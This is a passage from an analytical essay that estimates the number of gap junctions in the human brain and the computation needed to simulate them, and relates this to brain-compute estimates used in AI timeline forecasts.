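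In rodent barrel cortex, which processes touch from the whiskers, *The Anterolateral Barrel Subfield Differs from the Posteromedial Barrel Subfield* reports far fewer. Two types of parvalbumin cell averaged 5.1 and 9.6 spots of connexin 36 per cell, or about 2.5 to 5 partners if each partner shares two junctions with the cell. Part of the difference may be due to untraced dendrites, which would add to the count. Dividing the counts by the reported densities of 0.58 and 1.0 spots per 100 micrometres implies that only 900 to 1,000 micrometres of dendrite were traced per cell. Species differences may account for the rest.

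Some interneurons may have no electrical partners, because not all of them seem to express the gap junction protein connexin 36. *Expression of gap junction protein connexin36* found its gene active in about 80% of parvalbumin cells, 52% of somatostatin cells and 37% of a mixed group of other types. *Physiological features of parvalbumin-expressing GABAergic interneurons contributing to high-frequency oscillations* reports that parvalbumin cells make up 30–50% of cortical interneurons, so roughly 60% of all cortical interneurons probably express connexin 36.

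*Gap Junctions Link Regular-Spiking and Fast-Spiking Interneurons in Layer 5 Somatosensory Cortex* (Hatch, Mendis and colleagues, 2017) found that in mice 16 to 21 days old, coupling was as likely between these two classes as within them. Most researchers have assumed that interneurons couple mainly with their own type. If the finding holds in adults, counts limited to one type are too low.

### The thalamus, cerebellum and retina

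In the mature reticular nucleus, Vaughn and colleagues detected coupling in 83 of 501 tests, or 16.6%. Earlier paired recordings from juvenile rats and mice had found rates of 31%, 45% and 71%. Vaughn and colleagues think distance between neurons explains most of the difference, although coupling may also decline with age. They found one to four partners per hub neuron, but they treat this as a minimum because they tested only about six neighbours of each. *Thalamic control of sensory processing and spindles* reports a detailed simulation of this circuit in which each neuron had 2 to 20 direct partners, a range the paper describes as in line with experiments.

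Hoehne and colleagues recorded from basket cells, inhibitory interneurons in the outer layer of the cerebellum, in mature mice. Electrical synapses joined 35 of 60 pairs (58%), while inhibitory chemical synapses were present in 35 of 85 tests (41%). The team concluded that electrical synapses between these cells are more common than chemical ones.

But these percentages have different denominators. Hoehne and colleagues counted an electrical synapse once per pair because it works both ways, but tested for chemical synapses in each direction separately. A 41% chance in each of two directions gives an average of 0.82 chemical connections per pair, compared with 0.58 electrical ones. A simulator would therefore still have to handle more chemical connections, even without the excitatory synapses that basket cells receive from other neurons. Each cell also has few electrical partners. Amsalem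 and colleagues cite an estimate from rats of about four per basket cell and one per stellate cell, the other interneuron in that layer.

Photoreceptors in the retina provide the most thorough anatomical count. In *Analysis of rod/cone gap junctions from the reconstruction of mouse photoreceptor terminals*, Ishibashi and colleagues combined connexin 36 labelling with two kinds of electron microscopy. Each cone had about 50 clusters of connexin 36 and contacted 40 to 50 rods, while each rod had two or three clusters. The researchers detected no coupling between rods or between cones. Mouse rods outnumber cones by about 30 to 1, so the average photoreceptor has far fewer partners than a cone.

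### Why wiring maps leave gap junctions out

A connectome is meant to map every neuron and connection in a piece of tissue, but Vaughn and colleagues write that modern connectomes have almost entirely neglected electrical synapses, apart from one connectome of the retina. Gap junctions are tiny, and the usual tissue preparation can obscure them. Ishibashi and colleagues couldn't identify gap junctions in a public retinal dataset that had been stained to make cell membranes easy to trace. They had to infer the locations from separate connexin 36 images and then check them in new samples prepared to preserve fine structure.

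Gap junctions are hard to identify in images even in the nervous systems of small worms. *Comparative connectomics of two distantly related nematode species* left them out of its comparison because they were too ambiguous. A 2026 map of a nematode larva, *Comparative connectomics reveals stage-specific gap junction rewiring that reshapes avoidance behavior*, includes them but advises caution about the full network. It checks the junctions in the circuit of most interest against a second dataset. A large brain map that shows no gap junctions is therefore not evidence that the tissue lacks them.

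A newer technique called LICONN maps tissue with a light microscope and can label specific proteins. *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue* reports that LICONN found 0.054 electrical connections per cubic micrometre of hippocampus and cortex, more than the 0.039 inhibitory synapses in the same volume. The label was for connexin 43, which joins astrocytes, a type of glial cell, so the figure does not measure how common gap junctions are between neurons. A similar map using connexin 36 could supply that count.

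### The claim that 1–10% of human connections are electrical

Moroz and Romanova (2022) write in *Alternative neural systems*, an article about the evolution of neurons, that in human brains "only about 1%–10% of connections are electrical". They make this comparison in passing, without a citation or count, and none of the measurements above supports it.

According to the next sentence, *C. elegans* has the same distribution. Its synapses have been counted, and 890 of the 8,693, or 10.2%, are gap junctions. This share depends on what is counted. It rises to 12% if the 1,410 synapses onto muscles are left out, and to 19% (514 electrical connections and 2,194 chemical ones) if each connection is counted once, however many junctions or synapses it contains.

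The percentage of synapses that are electrical in the worm can't be applied to the human brain, because human neurons have many more chemical synapses. The worm has about three gap junctions per neuron. If human neurons also averaged three, with 1,000 to 10,000 chemical synapses each, 0.03–0.3% of their synapses would be electrical.

The human figure also implies implausible numbers of gap junctions per neuron. One percent of 1e14 synapses is 1e12 gap junctions. Since each gap junction connects two cells, 100 billion neurons would have an average of 20 each. Ten percent of 1e15 synapses would mean an average of 2,000. Fukuda's cat basket cells, which belong to a minority type known for dense coupling, had 60.

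### A rough human total

None of the partner counts below comes from human tissue. Campagnola and colleagues tested 2,546 potential connections in human cortex removed during neurosurgery and found chemical synapses in 7.8% of them, close to the 7.2% in mice. This similarity mildly supports using animal figures, but it is little evidence about gap junctions.

| Cell type and animal | Direct partners per cell | Method | Confidence |
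|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramidal cell, rat and ferret | About 0.25; 5 as a generous upper value | Paired recording, plus an assumed number of neighbours | Low |
| Large basket cell of the cortex, cat | About 30 | Anatomical count of junctions | Medium |
| Parvalbumin cell of the cortex, rodent | 2.5–5 | Connexin 36 labelling, assuming two junctions per partner | Low to medium |
| Cortical interneuron, rat | Fewer than 20–50 | Paired recording and cell density | Medium |
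| Thalamic reticular cell, mature mouse | At least 1–4 where coupled | Light stimulation with one electrode | Medium, as a minimum |
| Cerebellar basket cell, rat | About 4 | Electrical recording | Medium |
| Cone, mouse | 40–50 | Connexin 36 labelling and electron microscopy | High |

This estimate of the human total assumes that the cortex has 16 billion neurons, 20% of them interneurons. If 60% of the interneurons are coupled, with 5 to 30 partners each, the average across all interneurons is 3 to 18 partners. The assumed average for pyramidal cells is 0.25 to 5. Another billion neurons stand for cerebellar interneurons and all neurons outside the cortex and cerebellum, with a guess of 2 to 20 partners each. Each pair contains two cells, so the number of pairs is the number of neurons times the average number of partners, divided by two.

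| Group | Neurons | Average partners | Coupled pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortical interneurons | 3.2 billion | 3–18 | 5–29 billion |
| Pyramidal and other excitatory cortical cells | 12.8 billion | 0.25–5 | 1.6–32 billion |
| Other neurons, except cerebellar granule cells | 1 billion | 2–20 | 1–10 billion |
| Total | 17 billion | | About 7–71 billion |

Rounding up to 1e10 to 1e11 leaves some room for connections that slice recordings and labeling miss. This range is 0.001–0.1% of the number of chemical synapses, well below the published 1–10%. Counting gap junctions instead of pairs of coupled neurons, at two per pair, would only double it.

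The upper end depends heavily on the estimate for pyramidal cells, which is based on ten coupled pairs. The table also leaves out the nearly 70 billion granule cells in the human cerebellum because it assumes they are not coupled. If each had just one electrical partner, they would add about 35 billion pairs.

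## What electrical synapses would cost to compute

The computation needed to simulate electrical synapses depends on their number, how often the simulation updates each coupled pair, and how many operations an update takes. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Chris Eliasmith* (2019), Eliasmith suggested modelling a gap junction as a connection that updates at every time step instead of at every spike. With 1-millisecond steps and one spike per second, a gap junction updates 1,000 times for each spike through a chemical synapse. Carlsmith's threshold of 1,000 to 1 follows if an update takes as many operations as a spike. The spike rate and the number of operations per update are both uncertain, and changing them moves the threshold a long way.

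### The break-even ratio

The computation a chemical synapse needs each second is its number of incoming spikes times the FLOPs per spike. For a coupled pair, it is the FLOPs per update divided by the time step in seconds. The two kinds of synapse take the same total computation when

coupled pairs ÷ chemical synapses = spikes per second × time step × (FLOPs per spike ÷ FLOPs per update)

If coupled pairs are more common than this, they need more computation than chemical transmission does.

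The simplest update of an electrical synapse takes four operations. The program subtracts one cell's voltage from the other's, multiplies the difference by the conductance, adds the resulting current to one cell's input and subtracts it from the other's. Carlsmith allowed 1 to 100 FLOPs for each spike through a synapse and 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, so the break-even point varies widely across his ranges.

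| Spikes per second | Time step | FLOPs per spike | FLOPs per update | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 ms | 1 | 1 | 1 to 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 ms | 1 | 1 | 1 to 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 ms | 1 | 4 | 1 to 40,000 |
| 1 | 1 ms | 100 | 4 | 1 to 40 |
| 1 | 0.1 ms | 100 | 4 | 1 to 400 |

The anatomical counts suggest one coupled pair for every 1,000 to 100,000 chemical synapses. If each chemical synapse receives one spike a second and each spike takes 100 FLOPs, electrical synapses would need far less computation in total than chemical ones. If each spike takes only one FLOP, electrical synapses could need more, because chemical transmission would take so little computation. The ratio is therefore a poor guide to whether electrical synapses matter for the total, and it is better to work out their FLOP/s directly.

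### A worked estimate for the whole brain

Suppose the cortex has 4 billion interneurons with 30 electrical partners each. That makes 6e10 coupled pairs. Simulating them at 4 FLOPs per update and 1,000 updates per second would take 2.4e14 FLOP/s, about the peak output of two or three V100 processors. These inputs are generous, since the figure of 30 partners comes from large basket cells in cats, and counts in rodents are several times lower.

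Simulating the coupled pairs would take 2.4e14 FLOP/s, which is 24 times Carlsmith's lower estimate of 1e13, 24% of his central 1e15 and 0.24% of his upper 1e17. The comparison with the lower estimate is slightly unfair, because it assumes that neurons are updated only every 10 milliseconds. With the same time step, the coupled pairs would take 2.4e13 FLOP/s, still more than twice the lower estimate. But the units in such a simple model have no spikes or membrane voltage, so Ohm's law may not be the right way to couple them.

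Pyramidal cells could add noticeably to the total even if each has few partners. If the 12.8 billion excitatory cells had an average of 5 partners each, the upper value in the earlier count, they would add 3.2e10 pairs and about 1.3e14 FLOP/s. With an average of 0.25 partners, which the recordings support better, they would add only 6e12 FLOP/s.

| Assumption | Coupled pairs | FLOP/s (4 FLOPs per update, 1 ms steps) | Compared with 1e15 |
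|---|---|---|---|
| Low end of the rough human total | 1e10 | 4e13 | 4% |
| 4 billion interneurons, 30 partners each | 6e10 | 2.4e14 | 24% |
| The same, plus 5 partners per pyramidal cell | 9e10 | 3.7e14 | 37% |
| 60 partners for every cortical neuron | 5e11 | 1.9e15 | 190% |
| 1% of 1e14 connections electrical | 1e12 | 4e15 | 400% |

The row with 60 partners reflects a common assumption among people who build simulators. Jordan, Helias and colleagues (2020) write in *Efficient Communication in Distributed Simulations of Spiking Neuronal Networks With Gap Junctions* that each cortical cell is coupled to about 60 neighbours, compared with about 10,000 chemical synapses per neuron. They cite a 2007 review by Fukuda for the 60, but Fukuda counted junctions rather than coupled neighbours, and only on large basket cells. Applying that figure to the whole cortex is reasonable for stress-testing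 software, but it probably overstates the number of coupled pairs several-fold.

The last row assumes that 1% of human connections are electrical, the low end of an unsupported claim of 1–10%. There would then be 99 chemical connections for every electrical one. At one spike per second, the chemical connections would carry 99 spikes each second while the electrical one needed 1,000 updates, so there would be about ten times as many updates as spikes through synapses. Carlsmith's central estimate would then be too low unless a simulation could avoid most of the updates.

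### Whether every pair needs constant updating

A simulation already updates every neuron at every step to compute whether it fires. In the worked example, the brain has an average of 0.6 coupled pairs per neuron, so the junctions add an average of 2.4 FLOPs per neuron per step. Updating the neuron itself takes 13 FLOPs in the Izhikevich model and 120 in the Hodgkin–Huxley model, so the junctions add about 18% in the first and 2% in the second. These percentages don't change with a shorter step, which raises the FLOPs per second for neurons and junctions by the same factor. For the junctions to take as many FLOPs as the neurons in the Izhikevich model, the brain would need about 3.3e11 coupled pairs, more than three times the upper end of the counts.

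Gap junction updates may well outnumber spikes through chemical synapses, but they can't easily require more computation than the neurons they connect. This is probably the best reason to expect electrical synapses to have a modest effect on estimates of the brain's computing power.

More detailed neuron models don't necessarily change this. They may have to treat each junction separately, but their neurons also take more computation. One of the test networks for *EDEN*, a general-purpose neural simulator, has 45 electrically coupled cerebellar Golgi cells. Each cell has 319 compartments, so the simulator must update 14,355 compartments but only 472 synapses.

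A program probably can't skip updates in networks whose voltages keep changing. Smaragdos, Chatzikonstantis and colleagues (2016), in *BrainFrame*, ruled out event-driven simulation of the inferior olive, the densely coupled brainstem nucleus, because its cells oscillate even when they aren't spiking. Merging tightly coupled cells, as Marblestone mentioned, would remove some pairs from the computation, but typical coupling is too weak for that.

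Linearity helps in a different way. Hahne, Helias and colleagues (2015), in *A unified framework for spiking and gap-junction interactions*, rewrite the total current into neuron i as

total current = (sum of g × V over its partners) − Vi × (sum of g over its partners)

The program can calculate the second sum in advance. The first sum takes one multiplication and one addition for each partner. Counting both cells, that is four operations per pair, the same as before. The program saves operations when its solver takes several small steps within a larger one, because it can reuse the combined input instead of recalculating it from every partner.

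Longer time steps would reduce the number of updates, but they can also distort the result. Bolten and Hahne (2021) tested this in *Using ODE waveform-relaxation methods to efficiently include gap junctions*, with two identical neurons that received the same input. Their voltages should always match, so no current should pass between them. In the simplest method, each neuron receives its partner's voltage at the start of a step and treats it as constant during the step. Even with steps of 0.1 milliseconds, the spikes had shifted noticeably after one second of simulated time. The solver was taking smaller steps inside each 0.1 milliseconds, and a false current arose because each neuron's own voltage changed during those smaller steps while the value it used for its partner's voltage did not.

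Bolten and Hahne found that the simple method needed steps of about 0.001 milliseconds for acceptable accuracy, even with a correction that predicted the shape of each spike. With steps that short, the 6e10 pairs in the worked example would need 2.4e17 FLOP/s, above the top of Carlsmith's range.

I would be wrong to treat that as the cost of gap junctions in general, since much of the error comes from the method.

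If a program updates all neurons together and reads both voltages at the same instant, it computes a difference of exactly zero between two identical cells at any step size. The test also used strong coupling, totaling 30 nanosiemens per neuron. The measured average between neocortical interneurons is 0.2 nanosiemens, so a neuron with 30 partners would have a total of only 6 nanosiemens.

Hahne and colleagues found that coupling strength also matters in larger networks. They simulated 500 inhibitory neurons with about 60 electrical partners each. The simple method was accurate enough when coupling was weak. When coupling was strong, it made the neurons fire too slowly, and it also misplaced the coupling strength at which the network synchronised. In one version, the neurons were still out of sync at 0.3 nanosiemens per connection and began switching in and out of synchrony at 0.54. Average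 cortical coupling would fall below that transition, although the transition point depends on the rest of the model.

### Operations in the inferior olive

Smaragdos and colleagues counted the operations in a detailed model of the inferior olive. Each 0.05-millisecond step took 859 FLOPs per cell, plus 12 for each gap junction connection, or 4 if the junction was simplified. The junction figures cover only one cell's side of the connection, so computing both sides takes 24 FLOPs, or 8 for the simplified version, unless the program reuses the current calculated for the first side.

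Gap junctions accounted for 57% of the operations in the *BrainFrame* example, where each of the 96 cells was connected to all the others. Landsmeer, Engelen and colleagues (2023) gave each olive cell an average of 10 connections in *Tricking AI chips into Simulating the Human Brain*. With 10 connections per cell, gap junctions would account for 12% of the operations by *BrainFrame*'s counts, or about 4% in the simplified version. At 12 FLOPs per junction, a cell would need about 72 connections for its gap junctions to take as much arithmetic as the rest of the cell.

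The 12-FLOP version may also be more elaborate than necessary. In it, conductance falls by about half when the two voltages differ by 10 millivolts, and calculating that fall requires an exponential. Landsmeer and colleagues use the same formula and say it is based on experiments with connexin 36. But Curti and colleagues report a nearly constant conductance, which supports using the simpler calculation.

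Gap junctions slowed simulations much more than these percentages suggest. On one reconfigurable chip, Smaragdos and colleagues could simulate 7,680 cells in real time without gap junctions, but only 400 with simplified junctions and 310 with realistic ones. The chip spent time on every possible connection, whether or not it existed, so removing three-quarters of the connections didn't allow a larger network. *ExaFlexHH*, a later library for similar chips, has a related problem, because the number of memory reads for gap junctions grows with the square of the number of cells.

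Landsmeer and colleagues avoided this by storing only the connections that existed. They simulated a mouse-sized inferior olive, about 10,000 neurons, in real time on a single AI chip, using steps of 0.025 milliseconds. The human olive has 1 million to 10 million neurons. Even 10 million neurons with 10 partners each would form only 50 million pairs, less than a thousandth of the number in the worked example.

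### The cost of moving voltages between processors

Large simulations divide neurons among many processors, and gap junctions make it harder for those processors to work independently. In the open-source simulator NEST, chemical signals take time to reach their targets, typically at least a millisecond, so each processor can advance its own neurons for that long before it needs data on spikes elsewhere. When a gap junction links one of its neurons to a neuron on another processor, it needs the other neuron's voltage throughout that millisecond.

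Hahne and colleagues dealt with this by having processors exchange curves describing how each voltage changed during the interval. The processors then simulate the interval again with the new curves, and repeat this until the voltages settle. With steps of 0.05 milliseconds, each neuron's curve takes up 640 bytes per millisecond on every pass. Sending a spike requires little more than the neuron's identification number, and most neurons don't spike in any given millisecond.

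In a test with about 3 million neurons, each coupled to 60 others, one pass took 2.5 times as long as the same simulation without gap junctions. When 100,000 neurons were simulated on a single machine, one pass took two to three times as long. The total slowdown is this factor times the number of passes, so five passes would make the run about 12 times as long.

That overhead is substantial, but it was measured against neurons that had no chemical synapses either. Thousands of chemical synapses per neuron would lengthen both runs, so the proportional slowdown would be smaller. Hahne and colleagues found that communication accounted for most of the extra time in the large test, and that using more than 1,024 parallel processes did not reduce it further.

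Jordan and colleagues avoided much of this overhead by changing NEST to send each neuron's voltage data only to the processes that needed it. The earlier software sent the data to every process. For a network of 615,680 neurons with 60 partners each, the change cut the running time more than 20-fold, to 71.9 seconds for half a second of simulated activity, with the same number of junctions and the same numerical method.

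The arithmetic for the junctions was tiny by comparison. The published algorithm needs about 9 FLOPs to add one partner's curve to a neuron's input. With steps of 0.1 milliseconds and at most five passes, that comes to about 8e12 FLOPs for the whole run, which a V100 at peak speed could do in less than a tenth of a second. The actual run took 1,664 computing nodes more than a minute. Calculating the neurons' own behaviour took part of that time, but Jordan and colleagues suspected communication was still the limiting factor.

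Distributing the neurons differently might reduce the traffic further. NEST assigns neurons to processes in turn, which tends to separate neighbours. Jordan and colleagues suggest that placing neighbouring cells on the same or adjacent nodes would be particularly useful for gap junctions, since these connect nearby cells.

These running times can't be added to Carlsmith's estimate. Carlsmith assumed that a computer would have enough memory and bandwidth to make full use of its FLOP/s, and he warned that real machines often lack them. So gap junctions could make a brain simulation much slower on a particular computer while adding little to the FLOP/s he was trying to estimate.

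### What a change would do to AI forecasts

Cotra's 2020 forecasts used Carlsmith's estimate because training a system involves running it many times. If the amount of training stayed the same, a system that took ten times as much computation to run would take ten times as much to train. If a system ten times as large also needed ten times as much training, training it would take a hundred times as much computation.

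Suppose the computing power available for training doubles every two years. A tenfold increase in the requirement would delay a forecast by nearly seven years, and a hundredfold increase by about 13. But raising the central estimate from 1e15 to 1e16 FLOP/s would take more than 2e12 coupled pairs at the computation per pair assumed here, over 20 times the upper end of the counts. The 24% increase in the worked example would delay the forecast by about seven months, or 15 months if training grew in proportion. Both delays are small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates, which range from 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s.
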